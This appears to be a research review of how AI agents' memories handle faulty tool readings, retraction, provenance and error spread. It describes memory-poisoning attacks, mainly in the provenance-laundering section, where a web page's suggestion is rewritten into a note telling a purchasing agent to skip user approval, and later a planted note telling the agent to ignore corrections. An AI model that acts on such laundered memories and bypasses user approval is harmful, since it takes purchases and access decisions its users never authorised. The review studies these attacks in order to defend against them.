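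A test with real data showed the same weakness. Wang and colleagues used 24 security advisories for libraries in the programming language Go, whose developers list dependencies in a standard file. The model recorded 332 of 334 links. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a recheck, the agent published none of the objects that depended on an affected version if it used Tether, and 62% if it used fact memory. When the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, the model rarely worked out which stored versions it covered. The agent then published about two thirds of the affected versions themselves with either memory. It still held back the objects that depended on them, but only as a precaution because newer versions existed. Without that precaution, it published 54% of those objects.

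Missing links do more damage in longer chains. When Wang and colleagues deleted 5% of Tether's links at random, the agent published 5.8% of the failing objects. The same loss in Zhao and colleagues' test of MemoRepair left 61.8% of the affected items readable. That is roughly what one would expect if every item sat at the end of a chain of 18 or 19 links, since such a chain has only about a 40% chance (0.95¹⁸) of surviving intact. FALLOUT's chains are much shorter. An agent that keeps building notes on older notes for months could end up closer to the MemoRepair result.

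Extra links do much less harm. When Wang and colleagues added about 20% more links, all of them false, the agent was as safe as before but checked 30% of the unaffected objects instead of 15%. A memory writer that is unsure whether a note depends on something should therefore list the dependency.

### Dependencies that nobody states

In FALLOUT, users always say somewhere that one thing depends on another. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies dependencies that an agent often has to infer. For example, if a user is free on Friday afternoon, the agent may conclude that a 3 p.m. review is feasible. When the user later mentions a flight that afternoon, the message doesn't explicitly contradict the note about the review.

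The StateGraph system proposes pairs of notes that might be linked. For each pair, it uses a model to check whether one note would still hold if the other stopped being true and everything else stayed the same. This distinguishes notes that depend on each other from notes that only share a topic. StateGraph also looks for other support before it withdraws a note, so it could keep (e). Without that step, it wrongly withdrew 21.0% of the notes it should have kept, compared with 5.2% with it.

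StateGraph was tested on 50 cases written for the purpose. Its proposals included only 62.5% of the true links, so it missed more than a third before judging any of them. It was still better than the other memory systems at finding the notes that a change had undermined, scoring 79.5% on a measure that combines missed and mistaken withdrawals, against 64.3% for the best existing system. The test was small, and the researchers no longer know how many runs they averaged. Human annotators agreed only moderately on the type of dependency (kappa 0.56), so some links may not have a clear right answer.

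Other systems have not solved this problem. *TRACE* (2026) also uses one model step to propose links and another to verify them, but it does not guarantee finding every implicit dependency. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, supply the links by hand and leave discovering them to future work.

### How rewriting loses the source

An agent may know where a claim came from when it first reads it, but consolidation can erase that knowledge. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this. An agent reads a suggestion on a web page, and a model later condenses the session into a short note that keeps the suggested action but presents it as the user's habit or an established procedure. For the purchasing agent, a supplier's remark that most customers skip approval for small orders could turn into (d), "Don't ask the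 user about orders under 500 euros". The note contains no suspicious wording for a filter to catch.

Xu and colleagues propose that rewriting should never give a claim more authority than its weakest source had:

auth(q) ≤ the lowest auth(o) among the sources o that support q

The authority levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown sources, outside content, trusted tools, the user's history, things the user has explicitly confirmed, and the system itself. A claim's level can rise only through a separate event that the platform records, such as the user approving that particular action. Purchases and other risky actions need confirmed support. MemLineage has a similar rule but relies on estimated weights, while in this scheme the software that runs the agent attaches the labels and the model can't edit them.

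In one test, Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories for 30 attacks, and 93.3% of the attacks led to the forbidden action. With the rule in force, none did, and the agent could still carry out all 12 legitimate actions. As with MemoRepair, the zero success rate follows largely from the design, because the researchers supplied correct labels. When they removed 20% of the source labels, the system still blocked every attack but allowed only 81.4% of the legitimate actions. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of the attacks succeeded.

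It also matters when an agent checks where a memory came from. With memories written by the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, 86.7% of attacks succeeded, and a filter that looked for signs of an outside source after consolidation stopped none of them, because consolidation had already removed those signs. In another set of tasks, an operator who counted only forbidden actions would have missed most of the problem, because only 8.3% of that model's memories led to one straight away, while 99.0% presented outside content as something more authoritative.

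Models also lose the sources of claims when there is no attack. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, wrote 350 pairs of histories containing the same claim, which came from the user in one history and from a weaker source in the other. They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored some claims with more authority than their source had. In the other, it stored no claims from weaker sources. On average, the models left out 74.0% of the claims from weaker sources, kept 8.2% with the source intact, and stored 17.8% in a form that implied too much authority, which is about two-thirds of the claims they kept.

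The system can avoid this loss if it acts while it still has the transcript. Zhan and colleagues had a model pick out the main message behind each new memory, then labelled the memory by who or what had produced that message. The labels matched the reference labels for 98.7% of 4,453 memories. With the labels in place, forbidden actions fell from 16.9% of cases to none, and the agent completed as many legitimate tasks as before.

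This is much easier than what selective withdrawal requires. The labels distinguish only the user, the assistant and the tools, but to act on Thursday's report, the purchasing agent has to know that a note came from the stock tool and that the reading was from Tuesday. A single main source would also not be enough for (e), which has two.

### Finding the affected notes and correcting them

An agent that finds every note the fault affected may still write the wrong replacements. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures finding and replacing separately. It simulates a year of one person's emails, calendar entries and other records, from which a memory derives 48 items. Most are simple facts, such as a contact's employer, but six depend on the person's own definitions. For example, an "important contact" might be anyone with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in recent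 weeks. *MemShift* then revises or deletes some records, or changes a definition, and tests whether the memory updates its items to match.

Let m be the share of changed items that the memory fails to notice, r the share of its new versions that are right, and a the share of the unnoticed items that it answers correctly anyway. The share of changed items it gets right is then:

Update = (1 − m)r + ma

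Suppose an agent misses 20% of changes. It gets 25% of items right when it notices the change (r = 0.25) and 10% when it misses it (a = 0.10), so it gets 22% of the changed items right overall. Noticing every change would raise that only to 25%. If r were 0.95, noticing every change would raise it from 78% to 95%. Tracking dependencies is therefore worth little to an agent that can't recompute its conclusions.

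With Qwen3.5-9B, a memory system that never detected a changed definition got 7.5% of the affected definition items right. One that detected nearly all the changes and had the model work out new values got 6.7%. Four open-weight models each got at most 25% of such values right, while an exact calculation got at least 91%. The models did far better with simple facts. After records changed, Qwen3.5-9B updated these facts correctly 89.1% of the time, about as often as with the exact method.

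Stronger models narrow the gap. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 could see every relevant record, it got 91.8% of the definition items right, but it used up to 44,357 tokens on one item. A model can use fewer tokens by writing a small program for each definition, which is rerun whenever the records change. With programs written by Qwen3.5-9B, tracking changes raised overall accuracy after a redefinition by 25.4 points, nearly as much as with exact calculation.

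In the purchasing agent's case, a model could probably rewrite the note "Birch delivers in two days" from the original email. A note such as "Birch has met 95% of its deadlines this quarter" should come from a calculation that the agent can repeat. If the agent can't repeat the calculation, it can still withdraw the note, which requires only the first of MemShift's two steps.

MemShift also shows that tracking an item's listed sources can miss changes. In one version, the memory system monitored the groups of records that the model had cited for each item. It missed 16.9% of the changes after records were revised and 32.4% after a redefinition, mostly because a new record had become relevant after the model wrote the item. For example, a note that no supplier has been late this month can't list next week's late parcel as a source. Monitoring every source in full caught almost every change,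 but it also marked nearly every unchanged item for rewriting, much as a flush would.

A fault that hides information would cause the same problem. If the agent's mail tool had silently dropped a message from Arden on Tuesday, no note would list that message as a source. The agent would have to look for notes that depended on the inbox being complete. Designers using de Kleer's system are supposed to write down that kind of assumption in advance.

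### Measuring it on real logs

The most useful evidence would be measurements of deployed agents' *dependency recall*, the share of a note's real sources that the agent recorded. FALLOUT gives a rough idea of how much recall is needed. At 99.8% recall, Tether was as safe as flushing and took less work. At 84%, the agent published about one in eleven failing objects, and Wang and colleagues advise checking everything when even one such mistake is unacceptable.

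To measure recall, researchers would need logs of every input an agent saw before it wrote a note. People could label which inputs each note rested on, though StateGraph's annotators didn't always agree. Researchers could also rerun the writing step with one input removed and see whether the note changed. Because a model's wording varies between runs, they would have to do this several times and also rerun the step with nothing removed. This test finds the inputs that influenced a note, some of which may not have supported it, but the extra links would mostly just lead to more checks.

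The same logs should show how long the chains get and how often the agent records a failure that someone mentions only in passing. If recall is high but the agent misses a fifth of the failures, as one of the Qwen models did with passing mentions, better links won't help much.

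## Does a warning label work if the model still reads the text?

Once an agent knows which notes a fault affected, it can withdraw them or *flag* them, leaving them readable but marked as doubtful. The purchasing agent might keep (a), "Arden is out of stock", and add "unverified: the stock tool was faulty on Tuesday". A flag is easy to remove if the engineers find that they had the wrong day, and it lets the agent give a suspect note some weight before anyone has confirmed the fault. A program that applies Bayes' theorem can give a worthless reading no weight, but a language model reads the claim along with the warning, and the claim may still influence it.

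Some memory products already depend on such marks. According to *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), Graphiti by default still returns records it has marked as invalid, while Mem0 withholds records with an expiry marker.

### How a passing remark becomes a firm record

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) studied an agent that controls access to a company's resources. The agent can grant, deny or escalate each request. The clearance levels, from lowest to highest, are viewer, editor, admin and owner. Alice is a viewer, but the agent's memory lists her as an admin.

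The record comes from a remark in an earlier conversation. In one version, a user complains about the coffee machine and adds that Alice "made admin last Friday". Mem0 stored this as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", and LangMem, another memory product, wrote something similar. Kwon tried five such remarks with each of four models writing Mem0's records, and every model stored at least four of them without indicating any uncertainty.

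None of the five remarks expressed any doubt for the models to remove, although Kwon describes them as hedged. A smaller test with Zep is better evidence that hedges disappear. Zep recorded "rumor has it" claims about 11 of 12 people as plain facts, but did this with none of 12 "probably" claims.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. In another test, Alice's promotion was real but the company later reversed it. When the reversal came up in the same conversation, Mem0 and LangMem both recorded it, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted no requests. When it didn't come up there, both products kept the promotion as a current fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

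### A tag beside the claim, or doubt within it

Kwon then added an "unverified" tag to the records Mem0 had written. Without the tag, agents running on five different models each wrongly granted 72% of requests. With it, they still wrongly granted between 28% (Llama 3.1 70B) and 52% (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

A tag's effect also varied from one test to another. Sonnet responded least to the tag in the test with Mem0. But when Kwon gave the agents the false clearance directly, without Mem0, a similar label cut Sonnet's wrong grants from 77% to 18% and made no difference to GPT-4o mini or Qwen2.5 72B.

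Changing the wording of the claim often worked better. The table shows how many of all requests each agent wrongly granted with each version of the false claim in its memory.

| Wording in memory | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement that Alice is an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, citing a "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
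| "Reportedly" an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Kwon's explanation is that a tag leaves a confident claim intact, so the model can use the claim and ignore the tag. With "probably", the uncertainty is part of the claim. But "reportedly" is also part of the sentence, and it hardly helped. When GPT-4o mini and Llama explained their grants, they restated "reportedly an admin" as "an admin". Sonnet's explanations included the fact that nobody had verified the clearance in 18 of 19 cases, but it granted the requests anyway. A newer model, GPT-5.4, handled hearsay much better, with only 5% wrong grants.

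The tag and the rewordings come from different tests with different requests, so their figures are not directly comparable. The most effective wording, "recorded but never verified", is also much like a tag written into the sentence. In a second task, where agents approved expenses against an inflated budget, stating that nobody had reconciled the figure also worked well, cutting wrong approvals from 38% to at most 5%, while "probably" made little or no difference for three of the five models.

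For the purchasing agent, this suggests replacing (a) with something like "On Tuesday the stock tool showed Arden as out of stock, but the tool was faulty and nobody has checked since". Kwon didn't test a sentence like this, but the claim itself now includes the fact that nobody has checked, and it no longer states whether Arden has stock.

An agent can also avoid some of the problem when it writes the note. When Kwon told the model writing the records to preserve any hedge in the original, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements the user had made with confidence. This doesn't stop an attacker, who can write a confident lie. In the table, a forged reference to a "system of record" worked as well as a plain statement.

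### Telling the agent not to trust its memory

A stronger warning prevented wrongful grants but made the agents much less useful. Kwon told them that the record was known to be unreliable and that they should escalate any decision that depended on it. No agent then granted a request it should have denied. But when Kwon repeated the test with correct records, all five agents escalated every request, although they should have decided them. The "unverified" tag also made some models escalate needlessly. When the records were tagged but correct, Haiku escalated 74% of requests and Qwen escalated none.

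The agents were following the instruction. They had no evidence of Alice's clearance apart from the record, so they could only escalate. When Kwon gave three of them an authoritative directory to check, they decided every request correctly. The purchasing agent can similarly query the repaired stock tool. A warning to query it should be more useful than a warning only to distrust the note.

Zhan and colleagues also compared several kinds of marking on seven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used their paired cases, in which the user's statement supports a claim in one case but not in the other. The table gives the averages.

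| What the model saw | Forbidden actions taken | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source named in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with both its source and an authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

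The general warning reduced good and bad actions equally because both cases in a pair had the same claim and the same warning, so the model had no way to tell them apart. A developer who responds to Thursday's report by warning the agent about its whole memory should also expect fewer good actions, because (c) and (d), the notes about Birch's delivery time and the user's wish, would get the same warning as (a).

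The authority labels worked much better because they marked individual records. With a label alone, GPT-5.5 took 1.4% of the forbidden actions, though GPT-5.4 mini still took 33.1%. But these labels were always correct, and they covered what a record could authorise, not whether it was true. A model has to work out more from a label such as "the tool behind this note was faulty".

### What remains after a correction

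Even an explicit correction may not cancel a claim completely. Ding (2026), *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, mainly studies sentences that readers first misinterpret, but one experiment tests corrected facts. Ding built 200 items from ten templates. In one, the model reads "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." It then continues "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding compares the probabilities it assigns to the two days.

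A model might be more likely to produce the word "Thursday" just because it has read it. The control therefore changes the first sentence to "The dinner is on Thursday", so the model reads the same word but is never told that the meeting is on Thursday. Any preference for Thursday beyond that in the control must come from the overridden claim.

In eight of nine models, the overridden claim multiplied the odds of the old value against the correct one by about 1.8 to 10 (0.6 to 2.3 nats). The ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved away from the old value. These figures are relative to the control, so they don't mean that the models usually answered "Thursday". If a model would otherwise favour Monday by 1,000 to 1, a tenfold increase in the odds of Thursday still leaves Monday ahead by 100 to 1.

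Ding also traced how the old value reached the answer. A model computes an internal representation of each piece of text it reads, and later pieces draw on earlier ones through *attention*. In six models, the pull remained when Ding blocked only the answer from attending to the overridden sentence, but disappeared when Ding blocked all the text after that sentence from attending to it. The old value had apparently passed into the representations of later text, including the correction. In the other three models, two Qwen2.5 and one Llama, blocking only the answer reduced the pull by at least half, so the answer was drawing on the overridden sentence directly.

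If agents work in the same way, a warning that arrives halfway through a session may come too late, because the agent has already processed other text with the bad note in its context. Withdrawing the note and starting a new session would then be safer. Ding concludes more generally that appending a correction is weaker than removing the text it corrects. But the experiment measured next-word predictions on short, artificial passages, in open models of up to 70 billion parameters. The agents in Kwon's tests also had no trouble when they could check a reliable directory.

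Ding's models had the right answer, whereas Thursday's report says only that the tool was faulty. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to this one. They gave two small reasoning models, of about two billion parameters each, multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)". When the hint appeared in a supposed web excerpt, it multiplied the odds that a model chose the suggested answer by about 7 to 39 on average, depending on the model and the source. When a warning before the excerpt said that it was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer, the hint still multiplied the odds by about 3 to 8.

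Numerical statements about reliability also had little effect on the models. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, so its hint should make no difference. Yet the hint raised the odds of the suggested answer about fivefold in Gemma and fifteenfold in Qwen. Both models did move away from (C) when told that a professor thought the answer was *not* (C). They responded to a statement against the claim, which is like a rebutting defeater, but responded far too little to information that undercut the source's reliability.

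An agent shouldn't expect a small model to do the reliability calculation itself after reading "this tool was right half the time". Software can do the calculation and give the model only the result.

### Evidence that labels help

Hu and Ramachandran (2026) provide some evidence in favour of labels in *The Memory Trust Gap*. They tested four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 150 everyday tasks such as booking a room. The model's input included the correct value from an authoritative tool and an outdated note that gave a different value. When the note was left out, the models chose correctly at least 98% of the time.

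Hu and Ramachandran varied four features of the outdated note. The note either had a "[NOTES]" heading or didn't, had an older or a newer date than the tool's value, came from a plain or an official-sounding source, and appeared last or first. They tested all 16 combinations, a *factorial design*. To measure the heading's effect, they compared the average for the eight versions without it to the average for the eight with it. The other features varied in the same way within each group, so they can't explain the difference. The table shows how each change affected the share of answers that followed the outdated note, in percentage points.

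| Change to the outdated note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading removed | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Dated newer than the tool's value | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Placed first | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

Removing the "[NOTES]" heading made every size of Qwen3 rely more on the outdated note. It had a similar effect on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but none on one with 1 billion. So marking text can affect how even fairly small models use it. However, "[NOTES]" only identifies the kind of text, so the result doesn't show how well a warning label such as "unverified" would work.

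The larger models were more easily misled by a newer date. A consolidation system could accidentally mislead them this way. If it rewrites Tuesday's faulty reading on Wednesday night and dates the new note to that night, the note will look newer than a correct reading from Wednesday morning. The system should keep the original reading's date.

Hu and Ramachandran also come closest to comparing flagging with withdrawal. They gave the models both the outdated and current values without labels, both values with their sources and dates, or only the current value.

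| Qwen3 size | Accuracy: no marks | Accuracy: source and date | Accuracy: outdated value removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 1.7B | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4B | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8B | 41% | 95% | 100% |

Marking helped every model, and at 8 billion parameters it worked nearly as well as removal. But removal had an advantage because someone had already identified the outdated value. Removal also left the correct value visible, whereas withdrawing (a) leaves the purchasing agent with no information about Arden's stock until it checks.

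### The same problem in people

Psychologists call a similar pattern in people the *continued influence effect*. In a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, people read a report of a fictitious warehouse fire that first attributed the fire to negligent storage of volatile materials and later retracted this. According to *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, participants acknowledged the retraction but still relied on the false cause to answer questions about the fire. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* reports that the effect can persist even when researchers warn people about it beforehand.

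*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* reports that corrections usually reduce people's reliance on a false claim, but often not to the level of people who never saw it. *The continued influence effect and situation models* cites two meta-analyses, by Chan and colleagues and by Walter and Tukachinsky, in support of this general effect. The evidence is more mixed for impressions of other people. *Did he or didn't he?* suggests that a retracted claim may continue to influence these impressions only when it fits with other information about the person.

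People may keep relying on a corrected claim because they recall it without the correction, or because they never repair the mental model they built around it. An agent can also retrieve a note without its correction, as happened in FALLOUT. But Ding's models had both in context, so failed retrieval can't explain those results. The similarity doesn't show that people and language models make this error for the same reason.

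### A test on current agents

A correct authority label on each record is the best-supported form of marking, and Zhan and colleagues tested it on models released up to June 2026. Stating within the claim that nobody has checked it also worked well, but Kwon tested this mostly on older models. With weaker marks, even large commercial models acted on records they shouldn't have used. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so despite an "unverified" tag, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so despite a general warning. Ding found that a claim still has some influence after an explicit correction, but this result comes only from open models and may not hold for today's strongest agents.

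None of these experiments tests a current frontier agent on the purchasing agent's problem, in which it reads its own earlier note, learns that the tool behind the note was faulty, and has no correct value to replace it. Researchers could run many copies of an agent through the same faulty session, then withdraw the affected notes in some copies, tag them in others, reword them in others, and leave them alone in the rest. Copies that never saw the faulty reading would provide a baseline, as in the psychology experiments.

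Some notes from the same session should not depend on the tool, so that an agent can't do well by ignoring them all. The researchers should also let the agents consolidate their memories several times before the final decisions, because a model that can turn "rumor has it" into a plain fact might also drop the warning.

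## Do errors left in memory get corrected or spread?

If the purchasing agent keeps Tuesday's notes until something contradicts them, the harm depends on what happens to the false ones in the meantime. They might lose influence as new emails and parcels arrive, in which case the laboratory can wait. Or the agent might read a false note and repeat it in new ones, making the error look better supported each time. The clean-up would then get harder the longer the laboratory waited.

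### A memory that never deletes anything

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version of this loop. The memory starts with ten records about one fact, such as an invented company's quarterly revenue. Some records give the true figure, and the rest give it with one digit changed. At each of 150 steps, the agent reads eight randomly chosen records, answers a question about the fact, and saves its answer as a new record. The memory is *append-only*, meaning the agent can add records but can't change or delete them.

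Let f be the share of false records, n the number of records, and k the number the agent reads each time. Let γ(j) be the probability that the agent writes a false answer after reading j false records. The average change in f at each step is then roughly

(γ̄ − f) / n

where γ̄ is the average of γ(j) over all the samples the agent might draw. The false share rises if the agent writes false answers more often than they already occur in memory. Each new record also matters less as the memory grows.

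Now suppose that exactly one record is false. The agent draws it with probability k/n and then copies it with probability γ(1), so the next record is false with probability kγ(1)/n. The current false share is 1/n. The share will therefore tend to grow if kγ(1)/n is greater than 1/n, which means that

γ(1) > 1/k

For an agent that reads eight records, the threshold is 12.5%. This assumes that false records are still rare, that the agent reads at random and writes one record per step, that nothing leaves the memory, and that the agent answers correctly when it reads only true records.

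For example, suppose the purchasing agent has ten notes about Arden's minimum order, one of which is false. If it reads eight of them, it has an 80% chance of seeing the false one.

| Chance of copying the false note after reading it | Chance that the next note is false | Expected false share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1.04 / 11 = 9.5% |
| 12.5% | 10% | 1.10 / 11 = 10.0% |
| 25% | 20% | 1.20 / 11 = 10.9% |

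The threshold shows only whether a small error rate initially grows or shrinks. When errors are common, the outcome depends on the rest of γ. Gemma 3 27B wrote a false answer at most 10% of the time when up to six of the eight records were false, 93% of the time when seven were false, and every time when all eight were.

At those rates, if nine of the ten notes are false, the next one will be false with probability 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.94. But if the agent writes one true note, it will often read both true notes next time, and the probability drops to about 0.51. One early answer can therefore greatly change how much of the memory ends up false. In two of the Gemma runs, the agent first read seven false records and one true one. It answered correctly in one run and incorrectly in the other, and the two memories ended up 7% and 99% false, respectively.

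Those were extreme cases, and the rates are averages over many invented facts. Still, in 12 of the first 15 runs with five models, the direction of change after two steps predicted the outcome. Chen and colleagues haven't found a mechanism that explains this.

### Memories that clean themselves and memories that fill up

In a larger experiment, each of the five models had one run for each of 44 invented facts, and every run started with nine out of ten records false. Of the 220 runs, 173 ended with more than half of the records false, 39 ended with less than a third false, and eight ended in between. The average final share of false records was 79%, but only 18 runs ended within ten percentage points of that average.

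A memory that starts mostly true can end mostly false. When Gemma started with one false record out of ten, its memory ended mostly false in 10 of 20 runs. When half the records were false at the start, this happened in 15 of 20 runs.

Invented facts are an unusually hard case because the model knows nothing about them from training. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with two of the models and 36 capital cities from Wikidata, using other real capitals as the false answers. When nine of the ten starting records were false, 61 of 360 runs (17%) ended with mostly false records, compared with 76% for the same two models with invented facts. When only one starting record was false, 19 of 360 runs (5%) did. The models were also less likely to copy a false answer when they knew the true one. When every record they read was false, they repeated the false answer 71% of the time for the third of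 the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for the third they knew best.

Whether a run's copying rate was above or below 1/k correctly indicated the direction of change in the false share in 353 of the 360 runs that started with one false record. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the copying rate was measured in the same run whose outcome it was supposed to predict, and the false share fell in most runs anyway.

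The purchasing agent is closer to the case with invented facts, because a model's training data may include a country's capital but can't include whether Arden had gloves in stock on Tuesday.

More capable models did no better with invented facts. Starting with nine false records out of ten, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false memory in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20. Chen and colleagues had predicted a combined rate below one half, but it was 85%. Neither model is at the frontier any longer, but a newer one might not do better, because going with the majority is sensible when nine records agree, one disagrees and the agent has no other information. The agent would need evidence from outside its memory to identify the false records more reliably.

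### Four ways to change the outcome

In the first intervention, the researchers added such evidence by saving the true answer instead of the agent's at some of the 150 steps. They varied how many true records they added and when. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended mostly false, with 15 runs behind each figure. Without any added true records, 47% did.

| True records added | All at the start | Spread evenly | All at the end |
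|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Adding five true records at the start worked better than adding 45 at the end. Adding a true record to a memory of n records multiplies the share of false records by n/(n + 1), so it has more effect when the memory is small. Fifteen true records at the start cut the false share from 90% to 36%, while fifteen at the end reduce it by only about a tenth. Early records also influence everything the agent writes afterwards. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only three invented facts, but early additions still did best and late ones worst with 44 facts.

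The second intervention was a *self-consistency gate*, which saved the agent's answer only if it agreed with the majority of the records the agent had just read. The gate helped all five models when one record in ten was false at the start. When nine in ten were false, it made all five worse, and their memories ended up about 99% false. A gate like this wrongly counts the agent's earlier notes as independent confirmation, much as in the self-confirmation trap. Most proposed gates also use other signals, so the result doesn't show that all of them would fail.

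The third intervention replaced one of the eight records the agent read with the agent's previous answer. With few false records, this helped or made no difference in four of the five models, though the result varied between facts. With many false records, it made one model worse and left the other four about the same.

The fourth was provenance marking, which labeled each record with its source. When most records were false, this reduced the number of runs that ended with mostly false records in only two of the five models. The agent's own records were about as accurate as the ones it had read, so knowing that it had written a record gave it little reason to doubt that record more than the others. In all five models, random labels led to results closer to those with misleading labels than to those with correct ones.

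A label such as "stock tool, Tuesday" doesn't help the purchasing agent much until the fault report arrives on Thursday.

### When the agent searches its memory

These results depend on the agent reading records at random, but most agents search by similarity. Chen and colleagues also tested similarity search. When one in ten records was false at the start, switching to it cut the share of runs that ended with mostly false records from 53% to 3%. When nine in ten were false, the share rose from 93% to 100%. This test covered only two models, with ten facts each.

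The search kept returning the same eight records, so new answers were unlikely to change what the agent read next. The search also couldn't favour the true records, because a question about a company's revenue matches the right and wrong figures equally well. The 1/k threshold therefore doesn't apply directly to an agent that searches this way. No one knows how often the memories of deployed agents fill with errors like this.

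Many deployed systems can also replace old records, unlike an append-only memory. But replacing old records doesn't always keep a memory free of clutter and unsupported claims. According to *StaleBench* (2026), LangMem overwrites outdated values but also adds a new memory for nearly every statement, and it stores some claims that nobody made, such as that the user is probably interested in cycling.

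### Acting on a wrong memory

A false note can also do damage before the agent has copied it. *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) tested five models on web-browsing tasks with and without a piece of wrong advice in memory. Each pair of runs started from the same state, with settings meant to remove randomness, so only the memory should cause any difference. The advice was plausible and referred to real buttons and links on the site, but following it led to the wrong result.

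A separate model judged whether the agent's first action followed the advice. The last two columns below cover only the tasks where it did.

| Model | Followed the wrong advice | Success without the memory | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% | 23% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 46% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49% | 24% |

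All the models followed the advice about two thirds of the time. The models that succeeded most often without it lost the most, because they had more successes to lose. Only the drops for Gemini and the larger Qwen model are statistically clear. Because the researchers had chosen these 77 tasks for memory's effect on their outcomes, they built a second set of 231 tasks without selecting by outcome. On that set, wrong advice lowered success by 9.5 to 26 percentage points across four models, while advice meant for a different task changed it by less than three points.

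Once the agents went wrong, they rarely recovered. When wrong advice led one of the two Qwen models away from the path it took without the memory, the model returned to that path only 7% to 15% of the time, compared with 27% to 42% when the advice was helpful.

One group of tasks is especially relevant to whether an agent can wait for a contradiction before correcting a false memory. In these tasks, the website explicitly corrected the agent, but the agent's memory contained an instruction to ignore the correction. Success rates fell to zero for three of the four models and from about 14% to 2% for the fourth. An ordinary false note wouldn't usually include such an instruction, but an attacker could easily add one.

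Chen, Bai and Yuille also tested warning the model to verify the memory before acting. For Qwen3.5-27B, the warning reduced the damage from wrong advice by 17.2 points, but also reduced the benefit of good advice by 11.0 points. When the advice was good, it worked better to try each task without memory first and use the memory only after a failure. On the first set of tasks, this raised the same model's success rate from 40.3% to 50.6%, compared with 41.6% when it always used the memory. However, the agent must know that the first attempt failed and be able to try again, which the purchasing agent can't always do with an order.

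### Noticing an unstated contradiction

New information often makes a memory false without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an *implicit conflict*. In the paper's example, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions having broken a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning the user's commute shouldn't suggest it.

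Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such cases and hid the relevant messages in long conversation histories. In half of them, both messages were about the same thing, such as where the user lives. In the other half, as with the broken leg, a change in one thing affected another. For each case, they asked whether the old fact still held, asked a question that assumed it did, and made an ordinary request that depended on the new situation. In each pair of figures below, the first is for conflicts about the same thing and the second is for indirect conflicts.

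| System | Asked directly | Question assumes the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| Mem0 | 17% / 3.5% | 1% / 0% | 22% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
| Zep | 10% / 3% | 0% / 1% | 19% / 3% | 6.0% |
| CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

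Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ordinary models, usually accepted a false assumption in a question, although it could often identify the outdated fact when asked directly. Some of the cases are debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot. This is supposed to show that the user has moved, but a cautious assistant might think the user was travelling.

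Systems also failed when they did find the new message. LightMem, another memory system, retrieved it for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but still answered 99% of those wrongly. When a new message arrived, LightMem's search for related memories found the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of these as needing an update.

CUPMem is the researchers' own prototype. When new information arrives, it searches for memories that might be affected, including ones on other subjects. A model then decides whether to keep, retire or replace each one, or mark it as unknown. Marking it as unknown would suit (a), "Arden is out of stock", after Thursday's report. CUPMem and the other memory systems ran on GPT-4o mini, which scored only 8.7% without CUPMem. But CUPMem did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, so marking a memory as outdated doesn't guarantee that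 the agent will plan around the change.

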